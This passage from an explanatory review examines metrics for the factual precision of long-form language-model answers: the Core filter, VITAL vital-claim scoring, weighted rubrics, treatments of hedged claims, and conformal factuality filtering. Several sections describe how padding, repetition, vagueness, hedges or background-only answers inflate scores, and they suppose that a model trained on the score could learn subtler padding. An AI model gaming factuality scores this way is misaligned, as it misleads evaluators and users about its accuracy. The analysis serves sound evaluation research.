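The last condition removes repetition. "Dahl is a cellist" entails "Dahl is a musician", so Core can keep only one of them. The same applies to two paraphrases, since they entail each other. Core compares claims from the whole text, whereas most extractors work sentence by sentence and can't detect when a later sentence repeats an earlier one.

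The condition with $p_i$ guards against mistakes by the extractor, which sometimes produces a claim that the text did not make. The evaluator sets a minimum share $p$ of kept claims that must be faithful, meaning that they follow from the sentences they came from. The value of $p_i$ is $p-1$ for a faithful claim and $p$ for an unfaithful one. With $p$ at 0.8, each faithful claim contributes −0.2 to the sum and each unfaithful one 0.8, so Core must keep at least four faithful claims for every unfaithful one. The condition doesn't test whether claims are true, and a false claim is faithful if the text made it.

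The weight $w_i$ measures informativeness, meaning how improbable the claim is for someone who knows only what is true of everything in the domain. Jiang and colleagues express that background knowledge as a list of "bleached" claims. For biographies the list has nine entries, including that the person exists, breathes, has some abilities and is known to somebody. Given the list $H$, the weight of a claim $c$ is

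$$w(c)=-\log P(c\mid H).$$

A claim that is certain given the list has weight 0, and the weight grows as the claim becomes less probable.

To estimate the probability that a person is a cellist given that she breathes, Core uses a language model trained to assign probabilities to such inferences. The estimates were unstable when based on all the bleached claims at once, so Core tests the claim against each one separately and uses the highest probability.

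A second model checks whether any bleached claim entails the claim. If one does, the claim's weight should become zero. (The printed formula instead sets the weight to zero for claims that aren't entailed. This must be a slip, since the text describes the step correctly.) Core then subtracts a tiny amount from every weight, so trivial claims have a negative weight and the optimisation leaves them out.

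### Five claims worked by hand

Suppose a padded text about Ingrid Dahl, the invented cellist, yields the five claims below. As before, according to Wikipedia, she joined the orchestra in 1976. The probabilities are made up, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Claim | Probability given the bleached list | Weight | Kept | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl is a person | 1 | 0 | no | supported |
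| Dahl is a musician | 1 in 20 | 3.0 | no | supported |
| Dahl is a cellist | 1 in 200 | 5.3 | yes | supported |
| Dahl joined the Oslo Philharmonic | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | no | supported |
| Dahl joined the Oslo Philharmonic in 1974 | 1 in 20,000 | 9.9 | yes | not supported |

Core drops "Dahl is a person" because its weight is zero before the subtraction and negative after it. It can keep only one of "musician" and "cellist", and only one of the two claims about the orchestra. It keeps "cellist" and "in 1974", which give the highest possible total, 15.2. The next best combination, "musician" and "in 1974", gives 12.9.

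The filter lowers the text's score from 80%, with four of five claims passing, to 50%, with one of two passing.

The example also shows a drawback of Core, which is that it strengthens the incentive to leave out details that might be wrong. Dahl did join the orchestra, but the text gets no credit for that because Core kept only the version with the wrong year. If the writer had left out the year, the filtered score would have been 100%. The wrong year therefore lowers the score by 50 points with the filter and by 20 without it.

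Core can also lower the score of ordinary text. Dahl's original biography yielded eight claims, six of them supported. Core would remove "Dahl joined the Oslo Philharmonic" and "Dahl won the Nordic Strings Prize", because more detailed claims entail both. Four of the remaining six claims are supported, so the score would fall from 75% to 67%. The claims about the year of the prize and the reason for it both include the fact that she won, but Core would keep both because neither entails the other.

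### Why equal weights fail

Core could give every claim a weight of 1 and simply keep as many as possible. Jiang and colleagues use a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins to show what goes wrong. It yields four claims:

- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.
- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11.
- Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- Collins was a pilot.

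Each claim entails all those below it, so Core can keep only one. With equal weights the total is 1 whichever it keeps, so it may well keep "Collins was a pilot". The check would then cover almost none of the sentence's content and would miss a mistake about the mission or the year. With informativeness weights, Core keeps the most detailed claim, because that claim is always the least probable and so has the largest weight.

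Equal weights also favour splitting. Another sentence in the paper credits someone with excellent communication and interpersonal skills. The extractor produces one claim that mentions both skills and one claim for each. The joint claim entails the separate ones, so Core keeps either the joint claim or the pair. With equal weights the pair always wins, two against one. With informativeness weights, the joint claim $c_1$ beats the separate claims $c_2$ and $c_3$ when $w(c_1)>w(c_2)+w(c_3)$, that is, when

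$$P(c_1\mid H)<P(c_2\mid H)\,P(c_3\mid H).$$

This happens when each part makes the other less likely. People with one of these skills probably tend to have the other, so Core would still keep the pair here. The rule is more useful against a writer who covers every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed heads and tails, the extractor may list the joint claim as well as "heads" and "tails" separately. One of the three claims is true, for a score of 33%. With equal weights, Core would keep the two separate claims, for a score of 50%. But the joint claim is impossible, so its weight is enormous and Core keeps only that claim, for a score of 0%.

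The protection depends on the extractor producing the joint claim. If the text names two different birthplaces in separate sentences, the claims contradict each other but neither entails the other, so Core keeps both.

### Scores with the filter

Each cell below gives the percentage of supported claims before and after filtering. Some biographies are scored with a variant of FActScore whose extractor splits sentences into smaller pieces.

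| Texts and tool | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.7 | 35.4 → 5.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.2 | 40.5 → 7.3 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.4 | 36.0 → 4.4 |
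| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.4 | 72.7 → 1.0 |
| Places, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 | 80.7 → 1.2 |
| Places, VeriScore | 78.7 → 76.9 | 67.4 → 5.1 | 78.9 → 12.7 | – | – |
| Medical questions, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.1 |

With Core applied, every kind of padded text scored lower than normal text under every tool, usually much lower. The gap was smallest with finer splitting, where Mistral's uninformative biographies scored 43.6% and its normal ones 48.3%. Core usually lowered the score of normal text by less than six points.

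The score for GPT-2's uninformative biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%, so Core must have removed nearly all of their claims. A text with no claims left has no defined precision, and an average this low suggests that such texts counted as zero. If so, a filtered score of zero can mean either that everything informative in the text was wrong or that the text was true but uninformative. Counting such texts as zero is reasonable if the aim is to discourage padding, but the score then no longer measures only accuracy.

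The results for the repetitive texts are more puzzling. Before filtering, 78.0% of Mistral's repetitive claims passed, but the filtered average was 21.9%, and the paper doesn't explain why. If a biography states one fact twenty times, Core should keep one version, and the text should then score 100% or 0% depending on whether the fact is right. Given the 78.0% pass rate, one might expect the average to stay fairly high. Core may have lowered it by keeping the least probable paraphrase, which is also the most likely to contain an unsupported detail. For example, Wikipedia may confirm that Skilton was born in New Zealand without saying what is on his birth certificate. FActScore's penalty on short answers may also have lowered the average. If the researchers left it on, a text with a single remaining claim would score almost zero even if the claim was true, and much of the drop would come from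 the penalty.

Medical questions are the exception among normal texts: their score falls from 83.4% to 71.3%. The paper doesn't discuss this result either. Medical answers may contain many general statements that Core treats as trivial, or the entailment models may work less well on medical language. The filter lowered the score of normal medical answers by 12 points, while uninformative padding had raised scores on medical questions by only 0.2 points and repetition by 3.9. That looks like a poor trade, but if Core removed easy claims that had been hiding a high error rate, 71.3% is the better estimate.

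Filtering can change the score of a single ordinary text by much more than the average. Mistral's description of North Sentinel Island yielded 80 claims, including fragments such as "Despite the risks" and four versions of the statement that the Sentinelese are a people. Jiang and colleagues report that filtering changed this text's score by more than 80%. Mistral had written nothing as absurd as the trained model's filler, so much of the repetition came from the extractor.

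### Small models, simple attacks and no human labels

Jiang and colleagues wrote texts that ought to score badly and showed that they do score badly when Core is applied. They did not compare the filtered scores with human judgments of accuracy because, they say, these are hard to obtain and depend heavily on the instructions. Their results are good evidence that Core stops these particular attacks, but not that 49.6% describes the accuracy of Mistral's biographies better or worse than 54.0% does.

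In the only test with human ratings, a single annotator rated 40 ordinary Mistral texts for repetition and triviality. Core had removed few claims from half of the texts and many from the other half. If Core picks out the right claims, the second group should be clearly more repetitive and trivial. The average repetition rating was 2.80 in the first group and 2.85 in the second, and the average triviality rating was 1.50 and 1.70. The paper says that removal "correlated well" with both, but differences this small, with 20 texts in each group, could easily be chance. Across both groups, the average repetition rating was close to 3, which stood for a few facts repeated in different forms, so this model repeated itself noticeably without being trained to.

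The models were small even for 2024. Mistral-7B wrote the normal texts, split them into claims and checked the claims. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with those of GPT-3.5 on FActScore's original biographies, but the padded texts look very different from those biographies. The attacks were also easy to spot. A reader would not accept twenty sentences about Emmett Skilton's country of birth as a biography. A model trained to raise the score might find subtler padding, which is a question for the reinforcement learning experiments.

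Nobody in this study tried to beat Core, but a writer who knew how it worked could avoid claims on the bleached list and choose others that are nearly as safe, such as "Ingrid Dahl was born in the twentieth century." That claim does not follow from her existence, so it gets a positive weight, and Core keeps it unless the text also gives her date of birth. Nationality and profession also count as informative, even for people whom every reader knows, because Core measures surprise against a fixed list, regardless of the reader or the question.

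Core also lets through generic claims about other subjects. "The cello has four strings" gets a high weight because it is very improbable for someone who knows only that Dahl is a person. To catch such claims, Jiang and colleagues offer an optional factor, which is 1 if the original sentence is relevant to the request and 0 if it isn't. Because the factor applies to whole sentences, one that says Dahl "plays the cello, which has four strings" would probably count as relevant, and both of its claims would stay. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) addresses this more directly by labeling how essential each claim is to the answer.

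Someone must write a bleached list for each domain, or have a model write it, because a list for people is of little use for islands or drug doses. The list for biographies includes "is famous" and "is a star", which are false of most people. If a text wrongly calls an obscure cellist famous, Core discards the claim as trivial before anyone checks it, so the error doesn't lower the score.

Core also inherits the mistakes of its entailment models. When Jiang and colleagues tried three of them, the scores for individual texts correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but they ran the comparison on Mistral's normal texts, where there is less repetition to detect. Much depends on how strictly entailment is judged. In the paper's example, Core reduces nine claims about Adil Rami to four, but it keeps both that he is a football player and that he is a member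 of a football squad, which most readers would count as one fact. Because Core compares claims two at a time, it also misses a claim that follows only from two others together, such as a person's age at an event when the text gives the dates of both the birth and the event.

Core compares every pair of claims in both directions, which means 870 verdicts for a text with 30 claims and 6,320 for the 80 claims about North Sentinel Island. The entailment models are small, and the paper describes the extra computation as minimal.

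The program that Jiang and colleagues released does not apply the full method by default. Unless the user supplies a weighting function, it gives every claim the same weight, the setting that fails on Michael Collins. The instructions include sample code for informativeness weights, but the code lacks commas after most of the bleached claims. Python joins those lines together, so anyone who copies the code gets two entries instead of nine.

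### Removing duplicates in later work

Researchers have taken up the problem that Core addresses, but no one seems to have independently replicated the attacks or the filter. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites the finding that trivial claims inflate precision as a known weakness of splitting texts into claims. Other groups have developed their own methods for removing duplicates.

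*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) contains the best test of removing duplicates on ordinary text. Its tool splits a claim into a core statement and separate details, such as time or place, and counts each as one unit. In the paper's example, a sentence about two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won at the club Corinthians can produce two facts, one per trophy, each with the detail that he played for Corinthians. That would make four units for three pieces of information, so the tool counts repeated units only once.

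The researchers scored 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study with and without removing duplicate claims, using five different language models, and compared the results with scores based on human labels. Removing duplicates brought the scores closer to the human ones every time, reducing the average error by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points (for example, from 8.5 to 8.2). A small effect is to be expected, because nobody had written these biographies to raise the score. The human scores are also an imperfect reference, because they come from FActScore's own claims, which can overlap. The test doesn't cover trivial claims.

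Large language models can now do the comparison directly. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write reports, prompts a model to find duplicates across the whole document, including claims contained in other claims. Unlike Core, it keeps the more concise claim if that claim has all the information needed for the check, and the fuller one otherwise. This avoids some of the harsh treatment of details, such as the wrong year in Dahl's biography, but relies on the model to judge what the check needs.

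Better claim extraction can also prevent duplicates. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes uniqueness among its criteria for judging a set of extracted claims. In one of its examples, the sentence "Microsoft and Google released AI chatbots" yields a claim about each company and a third that covers both, and the set gets a uniqueness score of 0. An extractor that did better on this criterion would remove the repetition that evaluators themselves introduce. But if a writer repeats a fact in separate sentences, an extractor that sees one sentence at a time will still extract it twice.

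## Answers with the key fact removed or changed

Accurate detail can hide errors in an ordinary answer, just as padding does. When researchers falsified the fact that answered a question, FActScore fell by only six points, and when they removed the fact, it didn't fall at all. Scoring only the claims essential to the question exposes most of the false answers but misses many omissions.

### One wrong claim among several true ones

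*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority and its culture. One correctly names the Zhuang but gives their population as over 18 million, while the figure in the reference is over 19 million. The other names the Han, the majority group, and then describes them accurately. Each answer contains four claims, one of them marked false, so both score 75%, although the second gets the main question wrong.

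All claims have equal weight, so an answer with only the key fact wrong scores 80% if it has five claims and 95% if it has twenty.

How much an error matters also depends on what the text is for. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a medical consultation summary. Wrongly stating that the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

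A test that adds errors step by step can miss this problem. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues corrupted answers to 100 questions in four steps and found that a claim-based score tracked the errors better than a model judging whole answers. But in their example, which asks whom the United States won its independence from, the early steps mostly change dates. "British" becomes "Spanish" only in the fourth step, so the first three corrupted versions still answer the question correctly.

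### Editing one fact in 6,733 answers

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues introduced VITALERRORS, a test set of 6,733 questions drawn from six existing collections. It includes 3,000 single-answer questions, such as trivia questions and Google searches. The rest are open-ended, such as requests for biographies and questions from the StackExchange forums. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph and then edited its answer twice, once to remove the most important information and once to falsify it in a single sentence.

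One trivia question is which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The first sentence of the normal answer places him in the Apache tribe, specifically the Bedonkohe band of the Chiricahua Apache. The rest explains that he was not a hereditary chief and describes his resistance to American and Mexican campaigns. The second version drops only the first sentence. The third calls him a leader of the Sioux tribe but still places him in the Bedonkohe band of the Chiricahua Apache, so it contradicts itself.

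The removals may not always have worked. GPT-4o's editing instructions include a sample question about whether water vapour or air is denser. The sample edit deletes the opening sentence, "Air is denser than water vapor", but the last sentence still says that water vapour is less dense than air. If GPT-4o followed this example, some of the edited answers still contain the key fact. Removal also took out more than one claim on average, as answers to single-answer questions shrank from 22.4 claims to 16.9.

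### Why FActScore barely moves

On single-answer questions, FActScore averaged 82.6% for normal answers, 82.8% for answers with the key fact removed and 76.6% for answers with it changed. Only about four of the 22 claims in an average normal answer were vital, meaning essential to answering the question. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average share that were unsupported gives roughly 3.9 unsupported claims in a normal answer and 5.2 in one with the key fact changed. Changing the key fact therefore made the answer wrong but added little more than one unsupported claim.

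Removing the fact has even less effect because FActScore checks only the claims a text contains. By the same rough calculation, 82% of the deleted claims were supported, almost the same share as among the claims that stayed. The results on open-ended questions were similar, at 83.6%, 83.6% and 78.8%.

Wanner and colleagues also plotted precision over the first claim, the first two claims and so on. Precision starts at around 60% for falsified answers to single-answer questions and rises as accurate detail accumulates. It stays high throughout for the other two versions. Precision dips slightly between the first claim and the second, because the first is often an obvious statement such as "X is a song".

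Checking only the opening claims would catch many of these errors, partly because the editing model was told that the change would most likely be in the first sentence. In Min and colleagues' biographies, errors became more common towards the end.

### Scoring only the vital claims

The researchers' alternative, a set of metrics called VITAL, adds a step between extracting the claims and checking them. A model ranks the claims by importance to the question and labels each one vital, okay or less important. The model is instructed to ignore whether a claim is true, so a false answer to the question still counts as vital. Core's weights depend on how surprising a claim is, not on the question.

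If $V$ is the set of vital claims in an answer, then

$$\text{vital precision}=\frac{\text{number of supported claims in }V}{|V|}.$$

A stricter measure flags the whole answer if any claim in $V$ is unsupported. To measure recall, a model lists reference facts from source documents without access to the answer. Vital recall is the share of vital reference facts that the answer contains, and a second flag marks the answer if any of them is missing.

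| Single-answer questions | Normal | Key fact removed | Key fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers lacking a vital reference fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Vital claims per answer | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Falsifying the key fact lowers vital precision by 24 points, four times as much as it lowers FActScore, because the extra failure is one of fewer than five claims rather than one of 22. A falsified answer can still contain correct vital claims, as the Geronimo answer does, so vital precision doesn't fall to zero.

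Even for the normal, unedited answers, vital precision is ten points below FActScore, while roughly 85% of their other claims passed. FActScore therefore made these answers look more accurate than they were on the point in question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a related effect with VeriScore. When they filtered out claims irrelevant to the prompt, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every training method whose models answered at length.

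Vital precision should also resist padding, because it excludes trivial claims that the model labels less important. Paraphrases of a correct vital claim could still raise it, since the labelling instructions group claims about the same point but keep them all. Neither kind of padding can remove the flag, because adding true claims does not cancel a failed vital claim. The researchers did not test either measure on padded texts.

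### An answer with no vital claim

Another example is the question of who wrote Whitney Houston's "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". The normal answer yields 22 claims, and the two vital ones name the songwriters. With the names removed, 13 claims remain, none of them vital. They include that the song has an infectious melody and that Houston is a global pop superstar.

Because this answer contains no vital claims, its vital precision is zero divided by zero. The flag is 1 if any vital claim is unsupported and 0 otherwise, so the answer passes, as a perfect one would. The paper includes the example without a rule for scoring it. A writer could exploit this gap by giving only background.

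Removing the key fact lowered average vital precision by only 0.6 points. The drop should have been larger if the researchers had scored many answers without vital claims as zero. This weakly suggests that either few answers lacked vital claims or the researchers left those answers out.

When a question has a definite answer, zero seems the right score for a text with no vital claim, because it hasn't given that answer. An evaluator can count an open admission of ignorance separately, as a declined answer. Similarly strict rules already exist. Amatya and colleagues give zero precision to answers with no claims at all. In the document-based test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), an answer counts as inaccurate if judge models decide that it doesn't sufficiently address the request, even when the document supports everything in it.

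Such a rule would not catch every omission, because a claim's label can change with the rest of the answer. The song's release in 1987 is labelled "less important" in the normal answer but "okay" in the shortened one. A labelling model that raises the labels of the remaining claims may label one vital even though it doesn't answer the question. This could be one reason answers with the key fact removed still averaged 3.6 vital claims.

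Recall is better suited to detecting omissions, and vital recall falls from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact is removed. But the recall flag marks 54% of normal answers and 68% of those with the fact removed, a difference too small to identify individual omissions reliably.

### False alarms and open-ended questions

The precision flag catches 90% of falsified answers, but it also marks 45% of normal ones. Some of those normal answers probably contain real errors. It may flag others because the source documents don't mention a true claim. The paper does not report how many normal answers were wrong, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

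On open-ended questions, the flag marks 53% of normal answers and 74% of falsified ones. Vital precision falls from 82.7% to 75.4%, hardly more than FActScore does. These answers contain about 11 vital claims, so a single error lowers precision less and more claims can trigger the flag. If every vital claim independently had a 95% chance of passing, the flag would mark 19% of answers with four vital claims and 43% of those with eleven. The recall flag is nearly useless here because it marks 87% of normal answers and 91% of those with the key fact removed.

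A better model may not solve the problem behind these numbers. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nothing establishes whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. Someone who writes "tell me about Ingrid Dahl" hasn't said whether they care more about her orchestra or her prize.

GPT-4o wrote, edited and checked the answers, and it also assigned the labels. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with human assessors. On 20 questions, GPT-4o labelled 70% of its reference facts vital, while the assessors labelled 59% of theirs. Fully automatic scoring ranked systems much as the human-based methods did, with a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.90. The average correlation on individual questions was only 0.36 to 0.54, so automatic labels are more trustworthy for comparing systems than for judging one answer.

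### Why VITAL has no graded weights

Vital precision counts only claims with the top label, so an answer that names the right tribe and invents the rest of Geronimo's life would score 100%. In the image-based test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, by contrast, any contradiction makes an answer inaccurate. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the colour of the artist's name as white instead of black.

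Graded weights would be a compromise, but Wanner and colleagues did not adopt them because it is unclear where the values should come from. The weights would have to match what users care about, and might differ by topic or type of question. The researchers did try weights that decline steadily down the ranking, but this assumes that each claim matters strictly more than the next, which they consider usually untrue. These weights also separated the edited answers less clearly than the flags did, perhaps because they give the top claim little extra weight. If the weights of 22 claims run from 22 down to 1, the top claim carries 8.7% of the total, only about twice its 4.5% share under equal weights.

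Question-answering contests faced the same choice two decades ago and gave credit only for vital facts. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) found that the median score on many questions was zero, and proposed weighting facts by the judgments of several assessors. Dang and Lin, in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, later found that combining judgments this way made the scores more stable. The weights reflect human opinion, but every question needs several assessors.

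Ning and colleagues replace the assessors with models and weight a fact by how many of them state it. This is cheaper but may favour obvious facts, which most models will mention. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They apply these weights only to recall, so trivial claims can still inflate precision.

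*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a benchmark that checks an answer against a list of expected content. Critical items always get 60% of the weight, valuable ones 30% and context 10%, so minor items can't outweigh the critical ones, however many there are. An omission scores zero, and a contradiction scores minus two.

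When a question has one critical item, an answer that covers everything else on the list scores 40% if it omits that item and −20% if it gets it wrong. If the list had 15 equally weighted items and contradictions weren't penalized, the answer would score 93% in both cases.

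## Hedged, vague and withheld claims

A writer can usually raise factual precision by giving the decade instead of the year, adding "may have" or leaving out a doubtful claim, but the reader then learns less. All three are honest when they match what the writer knows, so a good score would reward them in that case and penalise needless vagueness. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, but one of them, deleting doubtful claims until a statistical guarantee holds, can leave most questions unanswered.

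### One fact at four levels of detail

Suppose a writer wants to add Ingrid Dahl's birth to her biography, in which six of eight claims are supported, but has only a rough idea of the date. The probabilities below are made up.

| Added claim | Chance that it is true | Expected precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl was born on 14 March 1951 | 10% | 67.8% |
| Dahl was born in 1951 | 60% | 73.3% |
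| Dahl was born in the 1950s | 95% | 77.2% |
| Dahl was born in the twentieth century | 100% | 77.8% |

A specific claim entails its vaguer versions, so it can't be more likely to be true than they are. The vaguest version therefore gives the highest expected precision. F1@K doesn't correct this, because it counts a supported century and a supported date as one claim each.

Vagueness can also lower a score. When three raters checked the same 50 claims for Song and colleagues, they agreed completely on 41 and found 15 of those inconclusive, some because the claim was too general to check. One claim was that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019. It didn't identify the review, and a search can't establish which one was meant. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so this one lowers the score as much as a false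 claim would. "Dahl was born in the twentieth century" is vague only about the date, and any source that gives her date of birth confirms it.

### Three treatments of "may have"

Suppose the biography says "She may have been born in 1951", and Dahl's Wikipedia article gives 1953. The extractor can drop the sentence as unverifiable, or it can remove the hedge and pass on "Dahl was born in 1951", which fails the check. If it keeps the hedge, the checker has to judge whether Dahl may have been born in 1951. Read literally, that claim is true of almost anyone about her age, but a strict checker would reject it because the article gives another year.

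How uncertain claims are handled can affect precision more than the facts do. Suppose another answer about Dahl makes ten claims. The writer is nearly sure of six, and all six are right. The other four, including the birth year, are guesses, and one of them is right.

| What the writer hedges | Hedged claims dropped | Hedges stripped | Possibilities accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 of 10, 70% | 7 of 10, 70% | 7 of 10, 70% |
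| Only the wrong birth year | 7 of 9, 78% | 7 of 10, 70% | 8 of 10, 80% |
| The four guesses | 6 of 6, 100% | 7 of 10, 70% | 10 of 10, 100% |
| All ten claims | 0 of 0, undefined | 7 of 10, 70% | 10 of 10, 100% |

If the tool strips hedges, a careful writer gains nothing by admitting doubt. If it accepts possibilities, a writer who puts "may" in front of everything gets a perfect score. Dropping hedged claims is a compromise, but a recall term then lowers the score because the dropped claims don't count toward recall. With $K=10$, the answer with four hedged guesses gets an F1@K of 0.75 if the tool drops them, 1.00 if it accepts them, and 0.70 if the guesses are written without hedges.

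It is hard to tell which treatment a given tool applies. According to Song and colleagues, FActScore and SAFE extract everything in a text, even hypotheticals, so their extractors probably wouldn't drop the sentence about 1951, but they might remove "may have" from the claim. VeriScore skips unverifiable content, but its definition of a verifiable claim doesn't mention hedges. Since a birth year is checkable, an extractor could reasonably drop the sentence, remove the hedge or keep the sentence as it is. Running a few hedged sentences through the tool before comparing a cautious model with a blunt one would show how it treats them.

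### Why a vaguer answer can be the better one

Models often give more detail than they have reliably learned. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born. The answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. The year was right, and the model seems to have learned it. "1958" alone would have been more accurate than any of the full dates and would have better reflected the model's knowledge.

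People adjust how specific their answers are to what they know. Yona and colleagues point out that a parent asked for a child's date of birth will give the day, while someone asked for a celebrity's may give only the year or decade.

Withholding a claim avoids an error but can remove useful information. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the example of a doctor reading a model-written case report. If the model is unsure of the diagnosis, a confident guess may lead to the wrong treatment, but omitting the diagnosis doesn't help the doctor. A report that gives 60% confidence in one condition and names two alternatives is more useful than either.

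### Conformal factuality

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete doubtful claims and guarantee how often the remaining text is free of errors. Their target is stricter than factual precision, because one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as wrong.

The method needs a confidence score for each claim and a set of $n$ answers with human labels, called the calibration set. For each of these answers, let $V_i$ be the highest confidence score among its unsupported claims. Keeping only the claims that score above $V_i$ would leave that answer without errors. The method sorts these values and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold for all future answers, where

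$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the share of faulty answers that the user will tolerate.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If a new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its $V$ is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that $V$ lies at or below the threshold is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The guarantee holds on average over many answers and doesn't apply to each topic separately.

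When the target is strict and the calibration set is small, one false claim with a high score can cause most of the claims in later answers to be removed. With 30 calibration answers and a target of 95%, for example, $k$ is 30, so the threshold is the highest score that any false claim in the set received.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections, and labelled the claims themselves. Their best confidence score came from having GPT-4 write five more answers and counting how many of them contained the claim. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the method removed around half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points on both Google search questions and maths problems, where the method removed a quarter and a tenth of the claims respectively.

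The filter removed about half of the claims from most of the biographies, so it did not simply delete everything from the difficult ones. The biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and his award nominations, but kept the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching, which a reader would still find useful.

The theory also allows replacing a claim with a less specific one, but the researchers tested only deletion. Deletion suits biographies, where most claims are independent. In a proof, later steps may depend on a deleted one, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

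The guarantee does not discourage padding. A trivial claim is likely to recur in all five extra answers, so it gets a high confidence score and is kept. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, since it contains no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that a high threshold can produce uninformative or even empty answers.

### Empty answers in the 2026 tests

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of answers that keep at least one claim after filtering, and calculates accuracy on those answers alone. It also measures whether the filtered text still contains enough information to answer the question, counting only cases where the original text did. This separates information removed by the filter from information the model never included. On biographies, maths and search questions, filtered answers were often of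 little use at high factuality targets because so many were empty.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, give figures for a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and for the older Llama 3.1 8B. Both could run up to three searches before answering. The researchers took 60 questions from each of three collections and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. These are the results at a target of 95%:

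| Model | Questions | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA (several facts needed) | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions (Google searches) | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA (trivia) | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
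| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

With the filter, about 83 of every 100 Natural Questions queries to GPT-6 Luna got no answer, 15 got a fully supported answer and 2 got an answer with an unsupported claim. The guarantee allows empty answers to count as correct, which makes the success rate about 98%. Without the filter, 65 of 100 answers were fully supported, so the filter cut faulty answers from 35 to 2 but also cut fully supported ones from 65 to 15.

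A better confidence score would probably lose fewer correct claims. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by how similar it is to the retrieved passages and how similar those passages are to the search query. A claim with the wrong year is almost as similar to the right passage as the correct claim is, so this score can't separate the two well. The small calibration sets also push the threshold up. The results are therefore a warning about the 95% target when it is used with this kind of score and small calibration sets.

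Accuracy among non-empty answers can also be well below the overall figure. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, reports accuracy of only 78% and 72% for these answers in two cases.

The guarantee fails if new answers differ from the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and tested on answers from a small open model, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly on maths. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy but left many more answers empty.

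The model can also learn to leave out low-confidence content itself. In *Factuality on Demand* (2026), the user sets the required level of accuracy, and the training examples omit as little of this content as that level allows. At the strictest setting, where the user asks for no errors, just 23.6% of the answers contained only verified facts, though the methods it was compared with produced no such answers.

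### Credit for the right level of detail

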